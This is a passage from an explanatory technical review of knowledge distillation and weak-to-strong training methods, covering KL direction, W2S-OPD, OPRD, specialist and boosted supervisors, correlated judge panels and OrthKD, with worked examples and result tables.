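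The direction of the KL divergence was largely responsible. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it barely affects tokens to which the student gives a very low probability. Suppose there are two possible digits, and the student gives the correct one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.99. The gradient pushing the student towards the correct digit is 0.011 with reverse KL. With forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability, it is 0.989, or 86 times as large. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, students learned far more of the new facts, whether the student or the teacher had written the text.

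Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with real tasks. On-policy distillation with reverse KL raised scores on competition mathematics by 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts. They also found that the advantage of distilled students over the original model shrank as the number of attempts per problem rose to 1,024. Much of the gain seems to come from making the student better at finding answers it could already reach. A developer whose supervisor knows facts that the student lacks should consider training on the supervisor's labels or written answers, or using forward KL.

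The broader explanation is still a conjecture, because none of these studies trained the same student with both labels and token-level grades while varying the supervisor's knowledge and wording separately. A study could do this by teaching some copies of the student new facts and others a new style, then using each copy as a supervisor in both kinds of training. If the explanation is right, a change of style should do much more harm in token-level training than in training on labels. The on-policy distillation experiments are also almost entirely in mathematics, with students of at most about 8 billion parameters.

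### Passing on only what a weak teacher learned

If much of a teacher's signal reflects its habits and limitations, it makes sense to pass on only what it learned. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, do this with a method called W2S-OPD. They take two small models, one of which is better at the task, and add the difference between them to the student's own starting predictions:

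$$q = \text{softmax}\left(z_{\text{start}} + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\right)$$

The $z$ terms are the models' raw scores for each token, which softmax turns into probabilities. The better small model gives $z^{+}$, the worse one gives $z^{-}$, and a frozen copy of the student gives $z_{\text{start}}$. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The student then learns from $q$ by ordinary on-policy distillation.

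Suppose a problem can begin with "factor" or "expand", and factoring is the better choice. A small model gives "factor" a probability of 10% before reinforcement learning and 40% afterwards, which multiplies its odds by 6. If the student starts at 20%, its odds are 1 to 4. With $\alpha = 1$, these are also multiplied by 6, giving odds of 3 to 2 and a new target of 60%. Copying the small model would only have taken the student to 40%. If the small model preferred "hence" to "so" equally strongly before and after reinforcement learning, that preference would cancel out and the student would keep its own wording.

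The student in the main experiments had 8 billion parameters and started at 17.0% on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Difference used | Best small model's score | Student's final score |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model before and after reinforcement learning | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| 0.6B and 4B models | 14.9% | 23.0% |
| 4B model with right and wrong hints | 14.9% | 18.4% |

In the first row, ordinary on-policy distillation from the trained 4-billion-parameter model gave 46.5%. W2S-OPD scored 5.3 points higher, which also put it above the teacher. On a test of following instructions, the student's score fell from 26.3% to 25.9% with ordinary distillation but rose to 27.0% with W2S-OPD. Large values of $\alpha$ made most results worse, probably because they moved the target too far from the student.

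The teacher in the first row was smaller than the student but far more accurate, so we can learn little from that result about giving up accuracy for dissimilarity. The second row is more relevant because the student gained 6 points even though both small models were less accurate than it was. A useful control would be to train the student on a sharpened version of its own predictions, since that can improve a student slightly without any outside knowledge.

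On-policy reverse distillation (OPRD), which Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, gives the small teacher even less control. The student learns by reinforcement learning from a program that checks its answers. The teacher only affects the size of some of the changes:

$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d$$

Here $g$ is the change that reinforcement learning would make to the student's token scores, $d$ is the direction in which the teacher's own scores moved during its training, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5. With that $\lambda$ and a $d$ of (1, 0), a $g$ of (2, 3) becomes (3, 3), and a $g$ of (−2, 3) becomes (−3, 3). So when the checker's signal opposes the teacher's direction, OPRD moves the student further from the teacher than reinforcement learning alone would.

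Park and colleagues measured these average scores on four mathematics benchmarks, using a 4-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The scores for trained students are averaged over five points during training, so they depend on how fast the student learned as well as on its final result.

| Model or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.7% |
| Student at the start | 26.0% |
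| Reinforcement learning alone | 39.4% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 39.4% |
| Reinforcement learning plus distillation | 44.0% |
| OPRD | 51.9% |

On a different set of three tasks, OPRD averaged 60.8% and W2S-OPD 49.2%. OPRD has an advantage in this comparison because it uses correct answers during the student's training, whereas W2S-OPD learns only from the small models. Reinforcement learning alone, which also uses correct answers, averaged 45.4%.

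Park and colleagues also compared the students' writing using 101 features, such as punctuation and connecting words. In all five categories, the student's style after ordinary distillation was closer to the teacher's than to that of a student trained by reinforcement learning alone. After OPRD, its style was closer to that of the student trained by reinforcement learning alone. This confirms that ordinary distillation passes on style, but not that the style caused the lower scores.

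OPRD depends on the student getting some answers right. A 1.7-billion-parameter student almost never gave a valid answer to a set of logic puzzles, so it could learn little from the checker. It stayed below 20% with OPRD but reached 40.5% with ordinary distillation from a larger teacher. The teacher's change can also include unwanted habits. On another puzzle, the teacher had learned early in training to write much shorter answers, and an OPRD student that copied this stopped improving at 52.5%. Measuring the teacher's change from a later point, after its answers had shortened, raised the student to 89.5%.

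## Training supervisors on different data

Choosing among existing models limits a developer to whatever differences those models happen to have. A developer can also train supervisors to be different on purpose, and there are three main ways to do it:

- give each supervisor its own domain, such as tax law or medicine
- give each supervisor a different sample of the same data
- train each new supervisor on the questions that earlier ones got wrong

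### Specialists by domain

In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) built specialist supervisors for image recognition by dividing the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet dataset among two, four or eight supervisors. With eight, each covered only 125 classes. The supervisors used AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and the student used the much stronger DINOv2.

A specialist like this loses almost all of its accuracy outside its domain. If every class has the same number of images, a supervisor that knows 125 of 1,000 classes can be right on at most 12.5% of the images. Specialists are only useful if each image goes to the right one, and without clean labels nobody knows which one that is. Liu and Alahi use the student model to choose the specialist for each image.

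1. Train the student on labels from a generalist supervisor that covers every class.
2. Have the specialists label each image, and keep the label closest to the student's current answer.
3. Discard labels that still disagree too much with the student's predictions.
4. Train the student on the remaining labels, then repeat with narrower specialists.

When the researchers used the correct answers to pick the specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised their combined accuracy by more than 5 points. When the student picked, the increase was about two-thirds as large. A student trained by eight specialists beat one trained by the generalist by more than 15% in performance gap recovered.

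Part of the increase on ImageNet comes from the way the classes are divided. Picking the right specialist narrows the possible answers from 1,000 to 125, and a generalist would also do better if someone told it which 125 classes to consider. A second experiment avoided this problem by using six specialists in different styles of image, such as sketches, paintings and photographs, since an image's style doesn't reveal what it depicts. The method still beat the generalist by 14% to 17% in performance gap recovered, although some of this gain came from discarding doubtful labels.

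Choosing the label closest to the student's answer can also discard complementary knowledge. Suppose the student mistakes a wolf for a husky. A specialist in wild animals labels the image "wolf" and a specialist in dogs labels it "husky", so the rule selects the dog specialist's label and reinforces the mistake. Jeon and colleagues kept this rule when they adapted the method to four other datasets, including wildlife photographs and product reviews.

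If the developer knows each question's domain, the student doesn't have to guess it. Park and colleagues trained one specialist for each of four reasoning tasks and matched every training question to its specialist. Ordinary on-policy distillation quickly brought the student close to the specialists' average of 44.7%, but the student then stopped improving. With OPRD, the student averaged 58.8% and beat every specialist at its own task. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 47.7%, so most of OPRD's lead over the specialists depended on using them as teachers.

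### Why a narrow specialist can teach a broader student

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives a mathematical model of a specialist teaching a student that knows more overall. Its example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This requires vocabulary and grammar, which are easy to learn but specific to that language. It also requires logical reasoning, which is hard to learn, but the student may already have it from pretraining because it is useful for many tasks.

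In the model, the correct answer is the sum of an easy part and a hard part:

$$y = \sigma_e(u) + \sigma_h(v)$$

The features $u$ and $v$ are two parts of the input, one for each skill. The easy function $\sigma_e$ tends to rise or fall with $u$, while the hard function $\sigma_h$ has no overall slope in $v$. For example, let $y = u + (v^2 - 1)$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normal variables. The average of $y \cdot u$ is 1 and the average of $y \cdot v$ is 0. A new network's first training step moves its weights roughly in proportion to these averages, so the network begins to learn from $u$ but not from $v$.

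The supervisor starts with random weights and takes one such step, so it learns only the easy skill. Pretraining has already made the student's weights respond to $v$. Moniri and Hassani prove that after one step on the supervisor's labels, the student responds to both features, which the supervisor never did.

However, the proof doesn't establish how accurate the student becomes, and it covers only a single training step. Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard skill, much as supervisor C's student in the house-price example learned to ignore size. A developer who uses a narrow specialist should therefore keep the training short and test the student's other skills during it.

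### Different samples of the same data

Supervisors trained on random samples of the same data all cover the whole task, so any of them can label any question, but they differ much less than specialists do. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a model on the other half of the data changed only about 10% of its answers. Splitting the data also leaves each supervisor with fewer examples, which usually makes it less accurate.

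Combining such supervisors doesn't reliably make up for this. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined five small models with equal votes, which they compare to the standard method of averaging models trained on random samples. The five together were more accurate than a single model in six of 12 comparisons, by at most 1 point, and less accurate in the other six, by up to 5.4 points.

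Their main method instead gives more weight to whatever earlier models got wrong. It adapts AdaBoost, a classic way of combining weak classifiers, to language models. After training each supervisor, which they call an expert, the researchers calculate

$$\alpha = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{\varepsilon_0}{1-\varepsilon_0}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the expert's weighted error rate on the training tokens and $\varepsilon_0$ is the error rate of the same model before fine-tuning. They multiply the weight of every token the expert got wrong by $e^\alpha$, and then draw the next expert's training tokens according to these weights. When the experts label new questions together, $\alpha$ also sets how much each one's vote counts.

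Suppose the original model gets 60% of tokens wrong and the first expert gets 20% wrong. Then $e^\alpha$ is 4 × 1.5 = 6. Multiplying the weights of the tokens the first expert got wrong by 6 raises their share of the total weight from 20% to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 60%. The next expert therefore trains on a sample on which the first expert's error rate would be 60%, the same as the original model's initial error rate.

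Agrawal and colleagues trained up to five 3-billion-parameter experts on half of each dataset and had them label the other half. A 7-billion-parameter student then trained on both halves.

| Dataset | One expert | Combined experts | Student of one expert | Student of combined experts | Student with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
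| Cause and effect | 81.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Mathematics | 61.7% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |

A student trained only on the clean half scored 56.0%, 83.5% and 62.9%. One expert's labels therefore added at most 1.5 points, while the combined experts' labels added 2.1 to 4.6. But the combined experts were also more accurate than the single one, so the students may have improved for that reason alone.

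Experiments with Pythia, an older family of models, separate the two explanations better. Agrawal and colleagues trained 15 pairs of experts and students on the cause-and-effect questions and averaged three runs for each. All 15 students did better with combined experts, by 1.4 points on average, although the combined labels were less accurate than a single expert's in eight of the pairs. In one pair, combining experts lowered label accuracy from 55.9% to 55.3% but raised the student's from 55.7% to 59.0%.

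This is some of the most direct evidence that slightly less accurate labels can produce a better student, perhaps because the combined experts' mistakes were harder to copy. But the number of experts varied from two to five, even among pairs with the same expert model. If the researchers chose whichever number gave the best student, that would explain part of the gain. Many of the experts were also barely better than guessing between two options, so the result may not carry over to useful supervisors.

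### Training on what earlier supervisors got wrong

A developer can go further and remove the problems that earlier supervisors have already learned to solve. In *Beyond the Best Teacher*, Lu, Chen and Tang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four 1.7-billion-parameter teachers this way. The first teacher trained on every problem. The researchers then sampled 16 of its answers to each problem and dropped the problems it solved more than half the time. The second teacher started again from the original model and trained on what was left, and so on. For comparison, the researchers trained four other teachers on random quarters of the data.

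On competition mathematics, the researchers gave each teacher eight attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any teacher got it right.

| Teachers | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| First teacher | 45.6% |
| First two | 51.7% |
| First three | 54.3% |
| All four | 59.3% |
| Four trained on random quarters | 52.7% |

Training teachers on unsolved problems seems to have produced more useful differences between them than splitting the data at random. Two teachers trained this way solved nearly as many problems as the four trained on random quarters of the data, with half as many attempts in total.

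The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the first teacher trained on as many problems as the four random-quarter teachers combined. Some of the increase from 45.6% to 59.3% also comes from having 32 attempts instead of eight. A better control would be four teachers that each trained on all the data with different random seeds.

Teachers 2 to 4, which trained only on unsolved problems, were slightly more accurate than the first teacher in mathematics but less accurate on the other tasks.

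| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 (all problems) | 15.5% | 19.2% | 26.7% |
| Teacher 2 | 16.4% | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| Teacher 3 | 16.0% | 18.5% | 25.2% |
| Teacher 4 | 15.8% | 16.1% | 24.9% |
| Student of all four | 16.7% | 20.8% | 28.5% |

The student learned by on-policy distillation and beat the best teacher on all three tasks. Its lead in mathematics was only 0.3 points on about 220 problems, which could easily be chance, but the lead was larger on the other tasks. A 4-billion-parameter version beat its best teacher by 1.4 points in mathematics.

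The way the researchers combined the teachers also affected the student's score. When they gave all four equal weight, the student scored 15.8% in mathematics, slightly below the teachers' average. Giving more weight to teachers that reliably solved a problem raised this to 16.0%. The full method also finds problems on which one teacher clearly does better than the other reliable ones, and trains the student towards the tokens that this teacher favours more than the others do. That raised the score to 16.7%. These gains are small, but they fit the idea that plain averaging dilutes knowledge found in only one teacher.

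Lu and colleagues did not train a student with the random-quarter teachers. So although teachers trained on unsolved problems cover more problems between them, nobody has shown that they produce a better student than teachers trained on random samples.

Training on earlier failures also requires clean data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training labels are wrong, and the first supervisor gives the true answer 90% of the time. It will disagree with about 95 of the 950 correct labels and at least 45 of the 50 wrong ones. If the next supervisor trains on these disagreements, about a third of its labels will be wrong, compared with 5% of the original set, so it will differ from the first supervisor but much of what it learns will be false.

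### A supervisor with different pretraining data

All these methods change what a supervisor learns after pretraining. Goel and colleagues' results include a natural experiment that suggests what different pretraining data might do. One of their four supervisors was phi-2, which Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text written by other models. All three students had their highest uptake rates with phi-2, at 50.2% for one and 44.2% for the other two, compared with an average of about 41% for the other supervisors.

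But all three students also had their lowest retention rate with phi-2, so the two effects may have cancelled out. If the groups of questions were of average size, 5 more points of uptake on 3% of questions would add about 0.15 points to a student's accuracy. A 1.5-point drop in retention on 10% of questions would cancel that gain, and at least one student's retention dropped by more than that.

The students may have copied phi-2 more closely, which would raise uptake and lower retention regardless of what phi-2 had learned from synthetic text. Size is another possible explanation, because phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters, more than some of the other supervisors. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers would need to pretrain models of the same size and design on different text, then use each one to supervise the same student.

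### Whether several supervisors avoid the trade-off

Using several supervisors might let a developer gain difference without losing accuracy, since each could correct the others' mistakes. This works only to the extent that their errors are uncorrelated. If $k$ supervisors are about equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

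independent supervisors. With no correlation, this equals $k$. With perfect correlation, it equals 1, however many supervisors there are.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. Doubling the panel to 18 at the same correlation would raise this only to about 2.4, while halving the correlation among the original nine would raise it to 3.5.

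A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A developer needs clean labels to know which judge is best, but the extra votes still added little. Choosing models from different companies barely helped either. Judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families.

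Kohli did not train students on the panel's answers. The benefit to a student could be even smaller than the formula suggests, because a student with enough examples already averages out random mistakes.

Usefully different supervisors may also become harder to find as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

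Another option is to take answers only from the most accurate supervisor and use a weaker one in some other way. Xu, Chen and Cao (2026) tried this in *OrthKD*, using scans for diabetic eye disease. Their two teachers had different designs but were trained on the same data. The weaker teacher correctly graded 2.6% of scans that both the stronger teacher and the student got wrong. The scores below measure agreement with expert grades, where 1 is perfect. The last column is from a dataset not used in training.

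| Model | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger teacher | 0.876 | 0.785 |
| Weaker teacher | 0.830 | 0.453 |
| Student without a teacher | 0.853 | 0.507 |
| Student of the stronger teacher | 0.878 | 0.587 |
| Student trained on both teachers' answers | 0.869 | 0.659 |
| Student trained on the stronger teacher's answers and both teachers' features | 0.885 | 0.728 |

The features are the numbers that a network calculates just before it gives an answer. In the last row, the researchers also trained the student to keep what it learned from each teacher's features separate. Without that step, the score was 0.883 on familiar data and 0.654 on new data.

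On familiar data, adding the weaker teacher's answers made the student worse, as expected if accuracy matters more than difference. On new data, adding them made the student better, even though the weaker teacher did badly there. Each result comes from a single training run, and the students also learned from clean labels. Still, a developer who tested only on familiar data would have rejected the weaker teacher's answers and missed a large improvement on new data.
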